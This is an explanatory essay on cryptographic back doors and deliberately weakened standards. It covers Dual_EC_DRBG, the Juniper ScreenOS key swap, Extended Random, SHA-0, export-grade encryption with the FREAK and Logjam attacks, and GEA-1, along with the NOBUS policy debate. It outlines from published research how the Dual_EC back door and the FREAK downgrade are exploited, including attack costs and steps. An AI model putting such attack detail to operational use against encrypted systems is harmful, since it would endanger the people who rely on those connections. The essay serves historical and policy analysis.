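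Brown later explained that he had tried to make the possibility of a back door known "at first quietly", through the patent and a comment in a March 2006 paper. He expected publicity to lead NIST and the ANSI group to withdraw the default points. But few cryptographers look for warnings in patent filings, and Certicom never drew attention to this one. The patent went largely unnoticed until Bernstein, Lange and Nadia Heninger presented it at a hacker conference in December 2013, after someone mentioned it on Twitter.

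The flaw was public after 2007, but hardly anyone pressed NIST to act on it. Most cryptographers assumed that nobody used the generator because it was slow and obviously suspect. Ptacek admits that he used to tell people online that nobody would ever use it, so a back door in it would be the stupidest imaginable. RSA had made little secret of the fact that BSAFE used the generator by default, but the researchers who would have objected did not know this until 2013.

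## Who could use the Dual_EC_DRBG back door in practice?

Anyone who held d, the secret number that links P and Q, could have used the back door with little computing power. In 2014, researchers attacked the software that protects web connections and showed that an old laptop would have been enough against one widely sold software library. Someone without d could take over the back door by putting their own Q into a product. An intruder did that in 2012 to security equipment from Juniper Networks, a US company that supplied the Pentagon, and Juniper's customers did not find out until December 2015.

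### The 2014 test on web connections

The attack needs about 30 consecutive bytes of the generator's output, and programs don't always send that many unencrypted. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) measured how much this matters in TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic.

A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the browser and the server each send 28 random bytes unencrypted, and the server also sends a session ID of up to 32 bytes. In the versions the researchers attacked, each side then picks a private number, sends the other a public value computed from it, and combines its private number with the public value it receives. Both sides get the same result and make the session's keys from it. An eavesdropper who can predict the server's private number can do the same calculation and read the connection.

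The 28 random bytes are two short of a full block, so the eavesdropper has to guess 32 bits of the x-coordinate instead of 16. This leaves about 2³¹ possible points (2.1 billion) instead of 2¹⁵ (33,000).

The researchers tested four libraries: the C and Java versions of RSA's BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel, and OpenSSL. Like Shumow and Ferguson, they made a Q of their own for which they knew d, and they installed it in each library. This was fairly easy in OpenSSL, whose source code is public. In the others they had to work out the compiled code and get around some of the checks that guarded it against changes. They then recorded connections and attacked them on a cluster of 16 processors:

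| Library | Consecutive bytes the eavesdropper sees | What he has to guess | Worst-case time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSAFE-C | 31 to 60 | 16 bits, at up to 30 starting positions | 0.04 |
| BSAFE-Java | 28 | 32 bits | 64 |
| SChannel, with an earlier connection to work from | 28 | 32 bits | 63 |
| SChannel, with one connection only | 30, partly altered | About 34 bits | 183 |
| Repaired OpenSSL, process number and counter known | 32 | 16 bits, then the microseconds on the server's clock | 0.02 |
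| Repaired OpenSSL, only the counter known | 32 | 16 bits, then the microseconds and the process number | 83 |

The attack times differ because of small programming choices unrelated to elliptic curves. BSAFE-C saves unused random bytes for the next request, so its session ID and public value together form 60 consecutive bytes, which always contain a complete block. The eavesdropper doesn't know where the block begins and has to try all 30 positions. Even so, the worst case took 31 seconds on one four-core computer.

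BSAFE-Java exposes fewer bytes that are useful to an attacker, only 28, because its session ID repeats the first 20 bytes of the public value and adds a fixed label that identifies the library. But the attacker can use that label to find servers to attack.

The attack can only predict numbers generated after the output it starts from, and SChannel generates the private number before the public value. But SChannel keeps the same private number for two hours, so an eavesdropper can recover the generator's state from an earlier connection, predict the next private number, and decrypt every connection in that two-hour period. An eavesdropper with only one connection must start from the session ID, which SChannel generates before the private number. Because SChannel changes the ID's first four bytes before sending it, the eavesdropper has about three times as many possibilities to check as with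 BSAFE-Java.

OpenSSL was the only library that used additional input. It mixed in the time, a counter and the program's process ID. The handshake reveals the time in seconds, but the attacker has to guess the microseconds and any unknown parts of the counter and process ID. Each unknown bit of the counter doubles the 83 minutes, so with ten unknown bits the same cluster would need up to 59 days. After breaking one connection, the attacker knows the counter and process ID and can break later connections in about a second.

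OpenSSL's version of the generator didn't work because a fault in a self-test shut it down as soon as it started, even though the module had passed FIPS validation. The researchers had to fix the fault before they could attack the generator. Bernstein and colleagues think it reasonable to guess that nobody ever used this version, but a company could have quietly fixed the fault in its own copy.

None of these attacks relied on the extra step that NIST added to the standard in March 2007. Three of the libraries used no additional input, and OpenSSL's session ID is two bytes longer than a block, which is enough for the attack to work under either version. If someone at the NSA wanted the step as a repair to the back door, it turned out to be unnecessary for these four libraries.

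### How useful was the back door against web traffic?

Each attack on an implementation other than OpenSSL typically cost between a thousandth of a cent and a dollar in electricity. Checkoway and colleagues estimated that about 100,000 processors, roughly as many as in the largest supercomputer of the time, could break a BSAFE or SChannel connection in under a second. An eavesdropper can record a connection without interfering with it and decrypt it years later.

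The attacker can sometimes get the server's permanent signing key as well as the messages. Some servers prove their identity with a type of digital signature that needs a fresh secret number every time, and anyone who predicts one of those numbers can compute the key. The researchers recovered such keys in their tests. With the key, an attacker can pose as the server, but he still needs the back door to read connections passively.

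Few web servers seem to have used the generator, which limited the attack. The researchers scanned the internet and got replies from 21.8 million servers. Only 720 had the BSAFE-Java label. About 2.7 million showed signs of SChannel, but Microsoft had made a different generator the default. The count is incomplete, because BSAFE-C normally adds no label and the scan covered only the usual port for secure web pages. It still suggests that Dual_EC_DRBG would have been a poor tool for collecting the world's web traffic in 2014, but much more useful against particular products.

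### Extended Random

Recovering the 32 missing bits is a minor obstacle to reading one connection, but it takes a lot of computing for an agency that wants to read a million. A proposed addition to TLS called Extended Random would have removed most of that work.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that anyone can join, writes the standard for TLS. According to the timeline in *Is Extended Random A Malicious NSA Plot?* (2015), the security engineer Eric Rescorla passed on a US government request for longer public random values in August 2006, two months after NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG. He and Margaret Salter wrote a first proposal that December and followed it with Extended Random in April 2008. *Extended Random Values for TLS* (Rescorla and Salter, 2009), the March 2009 version, lists Salter's employer on its front page as the National Security Agency and acknowledges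 that the Defense Department paid for the work.

Extended Random would let a browser request up to 65,535 more random bytes, and the server would answer with the same number. An eavesdropper would then see a complete block and part of the next, reducing the work from about 2³¹ guesses to 2¹⁵. The extension would also expose the standard's two larger curves to the attack. On P-521, a block is 63 bytes long, and the 28 bytes visible without the extension leave too many to guess, but 64 extra bytes would make the attack practical.

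The Defense Department's stated reason was that each side's public random value should be at least twice as long as the security level. That means 32 bytes for 128-bit security, and TLS has 28. Bernstein and colleagues found no attack that comes close to exploiting the difference, and they knew of no case of the NSA defending the length requirement. The values only have to differ each time, and a server that produced 10¹⁸ of them would have less than one chance in 10³¹ of repeating one.

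Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014) offers two explanations. Either the NSA wrongly believed that longer random values made TLS safer, or it paid for the proposal to make Dual_EC_DRBG easier to exploit. The first is plausible, because a large bureaucracy may well apply a simple rule about lengths to everything it buys. The NSA also put its name on the draft and discussed it in public. But the government made the request just after its own generator became a standard, and the change has no known benefit except to someone who holds d.

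RSA had added code for Extended Random to BSAFE, the library in which the NSA had paid to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default. The researchers found the code in BSAFE-Java, turned off by a single setting, and it worked when they changed that setting. The code could have been part of a plan, but by then RSA sold mainly to federal agencies and their suppliers, so it had a commercial reason to support something the Defense Department wanted.

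In 2014 Checkoway and colleagues had no evidence that RSA had ever shipped a version with the feature turned on. But an earlier survey had found that the browser or other client asked for it in about one connection in 77,000, and Matthew Green later wrote that some printers built with BSAFE did use it. The IETF never adopted the proposal or the three similar ones, and all four drafts expired.

### How Juniper's equipment became vulnerable

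A company can link its offices over the internet with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts everything that passes between them. Juniper's NetScreen devices, which ran an operating system called ScreenOS, provided VPNs for major banks, telephone companies and the US government. Stephen Checkoway again led the researchers who analyzed ScreenOS after 2015. They included several members of the TLS team and Rescorla, who co-wrote Extended Random.

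Checkoway and colleagues traced the vulnerability to version 6.2 of ScreenOS, which Juniper released in October 2008. Four changes in that release made it possible for anyone with the right d to read VPN traffic, and the attack would have failed without any one of them:

1. Juniper added Dual_EC_DRBG, with its own Q instead of the NSA's.
2. The software ran Dual_EC_DRBG every time it needed random numbers. The previous version had refreshed its generator only once in 10,000 requests, and from a different source.
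3. A programming fault sent out the raw output of Dual_EC_DRBG.
4. The public random value in the VPN handshake grew from 20 bytes to 32.

Juniper had not meant to expose Dual_EC_DRBG's raw output. Its design used Dual_EC_DRBG only to seed an older generator, X9.31, which was supposed to produce the numbers that left the device. The program was meant to run X9.31 until a counter showed that it had 32 bytes. But the seeding step used the same counter and left it at 32, so the program skipped X9.31. The seeding step had also put its 32 bytes from Dual_EC_DRBG in the memory used for the final result, so the device sent those bytes instead.

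The length of the public value mattered just as much. With 20 bytes, an eavesdropper would have had to guess 12 bytes (96 bits) of the x-coordinate, which is infeasible. With 32 bytes, he gets a full block and two bytes of the next to check his guesses against, the same amount Shumow and Ferguson used in 2007. Most other VPN equipment sends 20 bytes, and the researchers knew of no security benefit from sending more.

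A fifth change made the attack more convenient. Version 6.2 prepared public values in advance and stored them in a queue, which it usually filled before making any private numbers. A spy could therefore often decrypt a connection from its own packets alone.

The changes may not have been deliberate, even though they fit together so well. Juniper could have lengthened the public value because the new code produced 32 bytes at a time. The Defense Department's rule about random values would also give a length of 32 bytes, though nothing in the record connects that rule to Juniper's change. The shared counter looks like ordinary carelessness, and it was hard to spot. Several experienced researchers who expected a fault in that routine missed it until another researcher, Willem Pinckaers, pointed it out. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS had also missed it, and had approved the product on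 the basis of a generator that never ran.

Juniper replaced the standard's Q with its own, although Kelsey, the NIST cryptographer, believed that nobody had ever replaced the standard's points. The new Q should have protected Juniper's customers from the NSA's d. However, the replacement only helps if nobody knows the d for the new Q, and by 2018 Juniper had still not said how it had generated that Q.

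To check their analysis, the researchers bought a Juniper VPN device, a Secure Services Gateway 550M, and installed a Q for which they knew d. They set up three kinds of VPN connection and decrypted each one from a recording of that connection alone. A strong password would have protected only the connection that used the older version of the handshake with a shared password. In that setup, the password is mixed into the session's keys, so the eavesdropper has to guess it as well. The older version with digital signatures has no such extra secret, and the newer version doesn't mix a shared password into the keys.

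### The swapped Q

In the summer of 2012, someone who had broken into Juniper's network replaced the company's Q with a different one. Juniper sent the new Q to customers in official updates that August and September. The intruder also changed the expected answer in the generator's self-test so that the test would still pass, but left the rest of the generator unchanged.

Juniper unknowingly shipped the intruder's Q for more than three years. After press reports in September 2013 drew attention to Dual_EC_DRBG, Juniper wrongly assured customers in a published note that ScreenOS was safe because it used Juniper's own points and passed the output through X9.31. By then the points were the intruder's, and X9.31 had not run in the standard configuration since 2008.

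On 17 December 2015 Juniper announced that a code review had found "unauthorized code" that could let an attacker decrypt VPN connections. It also disclosed a second back door, a master password that gave administrator access to the devices. Outside researchers compared the old and repaired software and found the changed number within about a day. Its position next to the published constants of the P-256 curve suggested that it belonged to Dual_EC_DRBG. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015), a blog post written two days after the announcement, explains that Juniper had used a generator with a back door but "changed the locks", and that someone had then broken in and changed them again.

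### Who was the intruder?

Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) names the hackers as APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government. The article relies on two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. According to this account, Juniper learned in 2012 that hackers had stolen the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer, but did not realise that they soon returned and reached the server where it prepared new versions. Its investigators thought the hackers were after trade secrets, and reported the break-in to the FBI and the Defense Department as less serious than it was.

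In the same story, a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees said the Defense Department had made using Dual_EC_DRBG a condition of some future contracts. Some of Juniper's engineers knew about Shumow and Ferguson's 2007 warning and were concerned, but the company added the generator anyway to keep a large customer happy.

There is partial support for both claims. Juniper told congressional investigators that it had added the generator "at the request of a customer" but would not say which, according to CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*. A person familiar with the investigation also told CyberScoop that the methods pointed to hackers sponsored by China, a suspicion Reuters had reported in 2020. However, these accounts are anonymous and may all come from the same few people. Bloomberg is also unreliable on some dates. It says NIST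 adopted the generator in 2008 instead of 2006, and it dates the master password to 2014, while Checkoway and colleagues found it in a version they date to April 2013.

Juniper has said much less. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden on 17 July 2020, Juniper Networks (2020) attributed the break-in to a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit". It did not name the country or the customer. China's foreign ministry told Bloomberg that it opposed accusations made without conclusive evidence, and accused the United States of large-scale hacking.

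The Defense Department declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper. When CyberScoop published its report, the US government had not publicly said who was responsible. The NSA told Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report about Dual_EC_DRBG, but later said it could not find the report.

Nobody has shown that the intruder read anyone's traffic. The attack leaves no trace on the device, and Juniper warned customers that they had no way to tell whether it had been used against them. No victims other than Juniper had come forward by 2021. Still, the intruder almost certainly knew the d that matched the new Q, because replacing Q and adjusting the self-test would otherwise have gained nothing.

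It is even less clear whether anyone knew the d for Juniper's original Q. If the company generated its Q honestly, the Pentagon's condition gave the NSA no way to read this traffic. If the NSA or anyone else did have that d, the swap would have closed this back door to them on every device that installed the update. According to a 2011 document leaked by Snowden and cited by Bloomberg, Britain's signals intelligence agency had other, secret methods for breaking into at least 13 NetScreen models, with the NSA's knowledge.

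### Changing the lock

Juniper told Wyden that the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided" by Dual_EC_DRBG. Matthew Green, who worked on both studies, called this technically true. The hackers didn't get into Juniper's network through the generator, but once inside, they used it to make traffic encrypted by the company's products readable.

Juniper could reply that intruders who can edit the source code will find something to change, whatever generator it contains, and the master password is one example. But the password, which had nothing to do with Dual_EC_DRBG, was a cruder tool than the swapped Q. Fox-IT, a security company, claimed to have found the password within six hours of starting to look. Anyone who found it could use it, and logging in with it left a record unless the intruder erased it. Someone who finds the swapped Q still can't read anything with it. The generator's output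 also looks as random as before, so neither customers nor Juniper could have detected the change by testing the numbers the device produced.

Checkoway and colleagues argue that an intruder who wants to add this kind of secret access to a clean product usually has to make extensive changes, which raises the risk of being noticed. ScreenOS already included the generator, sent out its raw output, and used public values that were long enough, so the intruder only had to change one number and its test.

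This danger differs from the one that critics of back doors usually raise, which is that someone might steal the key. Even if the NSA had guarded its d perfectly, Juniper's customers would have been just as exposed. To keep a back door to itself, an agency would also have to stop anyone from changing Q in every product that contains it, including products made by companies whose networks it doesn't control. The members of Congress who questioned Juniper in 2020 wrote that an unknown party had changed the keys to a probable government back door, "likely to the detriment of U.S. national security" (quoted in *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*, from Ron Wyden's office).

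Juniper's first repair, in December 2015, only restored its own unexplained Q. The generator and the fault that exposed its output stayed in the product. Juniper did not promise to remove Dual_EC_DRBG until the press had covered the researchers' findings, and it announced the removal in 2016.

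## Why would an agency weaken standards that its own country uses?

An agency may weaken a standard that its own country uses if it expects to gain more from reading foreign messages than its own country will lose when someone else finds the weakness. It therefore looks for weaknesses that only it can exploit, which NSA staff call NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". In the known cases, the NSA generally corrected flaws that skilled outsiders could have found, as it did with the hash function SHA-0 in 1994, and favoured weaknesses where it expected to keep its lead. It lost several of those leads while people were still using the standards. By 2015, anyone could spend $75 to break a key of the length that US rules had allowed in exported software in the 1990s.

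### Weighing access against harm

During the Second World War, Germany encrypted its messages with Enigma machines and the United States used a machine called SIGABA, so the Allies could attack one without weakening the other. Buchanan's *Nobody But Us* contrasts this with the present, when governments, terrorists and ordinary customers run the same operating systems and rely on the same encryption. A flaw that exposes a target now usually exposes everyone else too.

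An agency that considers weakening a shared standard has to estimate how much the access is worth, how much harm its own side would suffer if a rival had the same access, and how likely a rival is to get it. Suppose, for illustration, that the agency has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing its exclusive access, and that it can go on reading foreign traffic after a rival finds the weakness. The chance that its access is still exclusive after eight years is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. The last column of the table shows how harmful a year of rival access can be, compared with the value of a year of the agency's own access, before the weakness does more harm than good.

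| Years the standard stays in use | Chance that access is still exclusive | Expected years in which a rival has access too | Harm per shared year at which the agency breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 2.9 | 2.8 times the value of a year's access |
| 16 | 19% | 8.7 | 1.8 times |
| 28 | 5% | 19.5 | 1.4 times |

Under these assumptions, a weakness that makes sense in a standard that will soon be replaced can be too risky in one that lasts for decades, and the agency can't control how long a standard lasts. DES was a federal standard for 28 years.

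The 10 per cent figure is invented, and the real risk would change over time. For a short key, it rises as computers get cheaper. For a secret number like d in Dual_EC_DRBG, it depends on how well the agency guards the number and on whether anyone can replace the matching constant. The agency may not notice when its exclusive access ends, because a rival has no reason to announce it. A rival that gains access can also decrypt any old traffic it has recorded.

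The answer also depends on the country. Buchanan points out that North Korea, which has little digital infrastructure to protect, faces no tension between attack and defence, while the United States faces an acute one. He quotes David Aitel, a former NSA scientist, as saying that even "the NSA cannot agree with itself on these issues". The agency's interception staff see the intelligence that a weakness brings in, but banks, companies and their customers would suffer much of the harm and may never learn the cause.

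An agency can avoid most of the harm if its own side doesn't use the weakened product. Heninger's lecture slides, *A History of Cryptographic Backdoors*, describe the Swiss company Crypto AG, which sold encryption machines to dozens of countries. The CIA paid it to weaken its algorithms in the 1950s and 1960s, then secretly bought it with West German intelligence in 1970. The owners agreed that any rigged algorithm had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to pass off as human error if someone noticed. The arrangement did American users very little harm. Agencies can't as easily keep their own banks and ministries from using a shared standard, so they need a weakness that rivals can't use.

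### What makes a weakness exclusive

Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, defended this approach in a remark that Buchanan quotes. If exploiting a weakness takes "four acres of Cray" supercomputers, he said, the agency has to judge who else could do it. If it decides nobody could, it is not "ethically or legally compelled" to get the weakness fixed, and may use it to keep Americans safe. Hayden was talking about weaknesses that the NSA finds. Adding a weakness is harder to justify, because the agency is then creating a danger and trusting itself to contain it.

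Like Hayden's supercomputers, some attacks on Diffie-Hellman are exclusive to those with enough money. Diffie-Hellman is a public-key method that lets two computers agree on a key using a large prime number. Most of the work of breaking it depends only on the prime, and many servers use the same few primes. An attacker can do one very large calculation for a popular prime and then break each connection that uses it with little extra work. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues estimated in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that a state could do this for a 1,024-bit prime. Breaking the most common one would expose connections to 18% of the million most popular secure websites. Breaking a second would expose connections to 66% of VPN servers.

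According to Buchanan, a machine that could break one such prime a year would cost several hundred million dollars, and the NSA's budget was more than $10 billion. Adrian and colleagues think leaked NSA documents about attacks on VPNs are consistent with the agency having broken such a prime, but nobody has confirmed that it did. If it did, the NSA left a weakness in place that also exposed American companies, and relied on rivals being unable to afford the same calculation.

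An agency can also be the only one able to exploit a weakness because it knows mathematics that outsiders don't. Differential cryptanalysis gave the NSA this kind of lead until 1990. Such a lead lasts only until outsiders have the same idea, and starting in the late 1970s the agency took several steps that might have slowed their research. The National Research Council's 1996 study records that an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineers' association that a conference talk on public-key cryptography by Stanford researchers, including Hellman, might break export law. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application, and later lifted it. In 1980 it offered to take over all federal funding of unclassified cryptographic research, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy. The White House decided that the National Science Foundation should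 also keep funding such work.

The NSA set up a voluntary arrangement in which researchers sent it their papers before publication. The National Research Council found that the agency had asked for only a few changes, with no apparent lasting effect on research. The NSA therefore had no reliable way to protect a mathematical lead once universities had begun studying cryptography.

A secret key can keep out rivals who are just as rich and inventive as the agency. In a design like Dual_EC_DRBG, even a rival with excellent mathematicians and a vast budget can't find the key, d, from the published points. The government also tried this openly with the Clipper chip. Checkoway and colleagues treat both as versions of "exceptional access", meaning encryption that is secure against everybody except the people who hold a particular key. A secret key keeps access exclusive more reliably than money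 or secret mathematics, but it protects only the original constants, and the intruder at Juniper replaced one of them.

### How agencies lose their lead

Critics of NOBUS argue that agencies overestimate how long they can keep these advantages. Jake Williams, who used to hack for the NSA, said after the Juniper case that "we can officially put the NOBUS argument to bed". His reading assumes the NSA had access to Juniper's equipment before the intruder did, which nobody has shown. The case still counts against NOBUS, because someone outside the NSA turned the agency's generator against an American company's customers.

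The best-documented loss involves a software flaw, not a standard. The NSA reportedly spent five years using EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, without telling Microsoft. One NSA employee said that "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable" if the tool got out, and another described the intelligence it produced as "unreal". A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained it. Someone, probably the NSA, warned Microsoft, which issued a repair. A month later, hackers used a version of the tool to infect hundreds of thousands of computers that still lacked the repair, and parts of Britain's National Health Service had to shut down. (The US government weighs whether to disclose such flaws under rules known as the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.)

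An agency can also lose the advantage that money buys. The Intercept's *NYU Accidentally Exposed Military Code Breaking Computer Project to Entire Internet* (2017) reported that New York University had left files about WindsorGreen, a US code-breaking computer project, on a server that anyone could reach, although some jobs on the project required a top-secret clearance. A man the article calls Adam found the files using only a public search engine for internet-connected devices. He thought that if China had downloaded them, the United States would have lost much of its presumed advantage in supercomputing. There is no evidence that China did, and it would still have needed money to build a machine from the blueprints.

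Buchanan thinks NOBUS worked well for a time, but that rivals have become more capable and exclusive weaknesses scarcer, so the United States should save such weaknesses for the most important cases. An agency that follows this advice would find it hard to justify weakening a public standard, because the weakness would spread to every product that follows the standard and be open to study for years.

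### SHA-0, the flaw that the NSA corrected

The NSA does not exploit every weakness it finds in a standard. In May 1993 NIST adopted the Secure Hash Standard, built around an algorithm the NSA had designed. A hash function reduces a message of any length to a short string called a digest, in this case 160 bits long. To sign a contract digitally, a computer signs the contract's digest. If a forger can find two contracts with the same digest (a collision), he can get someone to sign the harmless one and then attach the signature to the other. Finding a collision for a 160-bit digest by trial and error should take about 2⁸⁰ attempts.

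On 22 April 1994 NIST announced that the NSA's researchers had found a "minor flaw" in their own formula during a continuing evaluation, but it did not say what the flaw was. NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994) gave the correction, one extra operation in one line of the algorithm, again without explaining the problem. The revised version, SHA-1, became the standard in 1995, and cryptographers now call the original SHA-0.

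SHA-0 stretches sixteen 32-bit words of the message to 80, one for each round of mixing. Each new word is the XOR of four earlier ones. XOR handles every bit position separately, so the fifth bit of a new word depends only on the fifth bits of earlier words. An attacker looking for a collision can therefore plan changes to the message one bit position at a time, and each position has only 16 message bits, which allow 65,536 possible patterns of change. SHA-1's extra operation shifts every new word one place to the left, with the first bit moving round to the end. A change in one position then spreads to its neighbours, so the attacker can no longer treat the positions separately.

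Four years later, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, who worked for the French defence ministry, showed why this mattered. In *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*, they changed one bit of a message word and then chose changes to the next five words that cancelled its effect. They checked all 65,536 patterns for a single bit position and found 128 that fitted the way SHA-0 stretches a message. The best pattern led to an attack that needs about 2⁶¹ steps, while trial and error needs roughly 500,000 times as many. The same method gave no advantage against SHA-1, and they called this "strong evidence" that the revision had made the function more secure.

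The Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang had independently found essentially the same approach in 1997. If the NSA had kept quiet about the flaw, its lead would therefore have lasted only three or four years, and one of the groups that caught up was working for another government's military. In 2005, after SHA-1 had been in use for a decade, a team led by Wang found a theoretical attack on it too.

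This is good evidence that the NSA was willing to fix a standard, but it probably gave up little by doing so. A collision can help someone forge a signature, but it doesn't help an interception agency do what it mostly wants to do, which is read intercepted messages. Leaving the flaw in place would also have been risky for the agency's own side, because the Defense Department had approved the function for signing some classified data, according to NIST's July 1994 notice.

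At the time, NIST also left outsiders to work out from the mathematics whether the change was an improvement. It did the same in 2007 with the extra step it added to Dual_EC_DRBG, which looked similar but made the back door easier to use.

### Export-grade encryption

The US government has also weakened encryption openly, through export law. Until 1994 a company needed an individual licence to sell encryption software abroad, because the law treated it as a munition. That year the State Department let companies export approved software to approved countries without individual licences. Heninger notes that companies understood this to cover software with 40-bit keys, and a fast computer could try every such key in minutes. The State and Commerce Departments issued the licences, but the National Research Council describes the NSA as having a "strong advisory role" in their decisions.

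Regulators made some attempt to spare the users who would suffer most. The 1992 regulations exempted equipment built specifically for banking, such as cash machines, so foreign banks could buy these with strong encryption. Ordinary web software had no such exemption. When the US company Netscape introduced SSL, the forerunner of TLS, in 1995, it included weaker "export" options for foreign users.

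One of these options was a 512-bit key for RSA, a public-key method that an attacker can break by factoring a large number. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), such keys seemed strong enough for everyday use but weak enough for the US government to break. This is the NOBUS argument again, but here the advantage was based on money, and the numbers were public. The advantage did not last. Researchers first publicly factored a 512-bit number in 1999, the same year the IETF published TLS 1.0, which still included the export options.

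The government relaxed the rules for mass-market and open-source software in 2000, so there was little reason left to use the weak options. Vendors kept them so that old and new software could still talk to each other. Fifteen years later, researchers found that an attacker could force modern browsers to use them, in an attack known as FREAK:

1. A browser sends the server a list of the encryption methods it supports, with no export option on it.
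2. An attacker who controls part of the network changes the list, so that it asks for export-grade RSA.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit key.
4. The browser should reject the key because it never asked for one, but a fault in many browsers made them accept it.
5. The attacker factors the 512-bit number and can then read and alter the connection.

In *A Messy State of the Union* (2015), Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues found faults like the one in step 4 by systematically sending TLS software messages in unexpected orders. In March 2015, 37% of servers with certificates that browsers trusted still offered export-grade RSA, including the server for the NSA's public site, nsa.gov. Heninger estimates that by then anyone could factor a 512-bit key in three to four hours on rented computers for $75.

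Logjam, another attack from 2015, did much the same to Diffie-Hellman. Adrian and colleagues did the large calculation for the most common 512-bit prime. They could then downgrade connections to 80% of the servers that still offered the export version, and break each connection as it happened.

Most of the people FREAK exposed were not the foreigners the rules had targeted. Americans used the same browsers and servers, which supported both strong and weak encryption, so an attacker only had to make them use the weak kind. The attack also required the programming fault in step 4, but that fault did serious damage only because the software still contained an option that the government had wanted to be breakable.

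### GEA-1 and the evidence for agency involvement

Export rules seem to have weakened at least one cipher less openly. French designers produced GEA-1 in 1998 to encrypt mobile data on 2G phone networks. In 2021 researchers found an attack that takes about 2⁴⁰ steps, so GEA-1 was about as strong as a cipher with a 40-bit key, whatever key length the phone used. According to Heninger, the design requirements called for a cipher that companies could export under the rules of the time, with its strength optimised within that limit.

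Heninger hypothesizes that the designers aimed for exactly 40 bits to satisfy European export rules. This seems likely, since the designers had instructions in writing to meet export limits and the attack takes almost exactly as much work as a 40-bit limit would imply. The rules were public, but people who bought phones had no way to know that the rules had affected the cipher. Heninger does not claim that an intelligence agency designed the weakness, and the requirement is evidence only that somebody wanted a cipher that companies could export.

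The cases in which the evidence identifies a weakness can be set side by side:

| Standard | Date | Weakness | Who asked for it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 56-bit key | The NSA, which had wanted 48 bits | A public machine searched the keys in 1998, and NIST withdrew DES in 2005 |
| SHA-0 | 1993 | Collisions in about 2⁶¹ steps | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | The NSA reported the flaw, and NIST replaced the function by 1995 |
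| Export options in SSL and TLS | 1995 | Short keys, such as 512-bit RSA | US export rules, with advice from the NSA | The rules eased in 2000, but attacks still worked in 2015 |
| GEA-1 | 1998 | About 40 bits of real strength | Probably designers who had to meet export rules | Researchers published an attack in 2021 |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | 2006 | Output predictable to anyone who holds d | Very probably the NSA | NIST removed it in 2015 |

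The NSA's role in the DES key is well documented, and the evidence that it built the Dual_EC_DRBG back door is strong but circumstantial. The export options were government policy, so they are weaker evidence of what intelligence agencies do in secret. An export limit can also lead designers to weaken a cipher even if no agency alters it.

Some other standards are only suspected of having been weakened. When NIST proposed the Digital Signature Algorithm in the early 1990s, critics warned that whoever chose its prime number could pick one that let them forge signatures easily. According to *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016), the standard suggests generating the prime from a published seed to rule this out, but users seldom publish one. The danger is real, but nobody has shown that the NSA or anyone else used such a prime in a standard. Russia faces similar suspicions.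 Heninger notes that academics found several weaknesses in two algorithms that Russia had submitted to ISO, the hash function Streebog and the cipher Kuznyechik. That doesn't prove that anyone put the weaknesses there deliberately.

### Does intelligence justify the risk?

The best defence of weakening a standard is that foreign intelligence saves lives and that an agency can't collect it if every target has unbreakable encryption. US law permits such collection, and American leaders rely on it. Buchanan reports that in 2012 the president's daily intelligence briefing drew 1,477 times on material from PRISM, a programme in which US companies hand over data about particular foreign targets. He also thinks that default encryption gives agencies more reason to attack the encryption itself, because it makes messages harder to collect from cables and companies.

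Defenders can add that the government announced some of these weaknesses and let people challenge them. Everyone could see how long the DES key was, and exporters knew what the law allowed. In 1996 a judge in California ruled the export rules unconstitutional because computer code is a form of speech. The government eventually relaxed the policy.

The intelligence argument is a strong case for spying, but it doesn't show that an agency has to weaken standards. PRISM works through legal demands on companies, and the NSA also taps cables and breaks into individual devices. The cryptographer Adi Shamir has observed that attackers usually bypass cryptography instead of breaking it. The case for weakening standards therefore depends on how much a weak standard adds to these other methods, and no government has published evidence on that. Governments might keep such evidence secret because a target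 who learns which cipher an agency can read will stop using it. But the public then has to take the benefit on trust, while the FREAK and Juniper cases show the harm.

Weak standards also outlast the reasons for them. The export options remained in web software for 15 years after the United States eased its rules, and 23 years passed between the design of GEA-1 and the published attack. Heninger concludes that technical back doors "don't go away when the political environment changes".

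The damage to trust is harder to measure. Buchanan argues that Dual_EC_DRBG could spread only because companies trusted the US government's approval, and that Russia or Iran could hardly have done the same. An agency that abuses this trust makes others less willing to adopt its later standards, even sound ones. In 2013 the NSA introduced Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small devices, and submitted them to ISO. Critics thought their safety margins were too small, and Heninger writes that mistrust of the NSA led one ISO working group to reject them, although others later adopted them. Kostyuk and Landau found that the Dual_EC_DRBG scandal made some governments and companies more eager to write their own standards instead of relying on NIST.

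But Kostyuk and Landau also conclude that NIST regained the trust of cryptographers internationally, which they connect to 15 years of earlier cooperation. A standards body with a weaker record might not recover as well.

### Is there a pattern?

The NSA seems to have strengthened standards against attacks that a clever outsider could discover with few resources, and to have weakened them where an attacker would need a lot of money or a secret number. The S-boxes in DES and the correction to SHA-0 are examples of strengthening, and academics with ordinary computers later found the attacks that both had blocked. Breaking the DES key or the keys allowed under the export limits was supposed to take a government's budget, and exploiting Dual_EC_DRBG required the secret number d.

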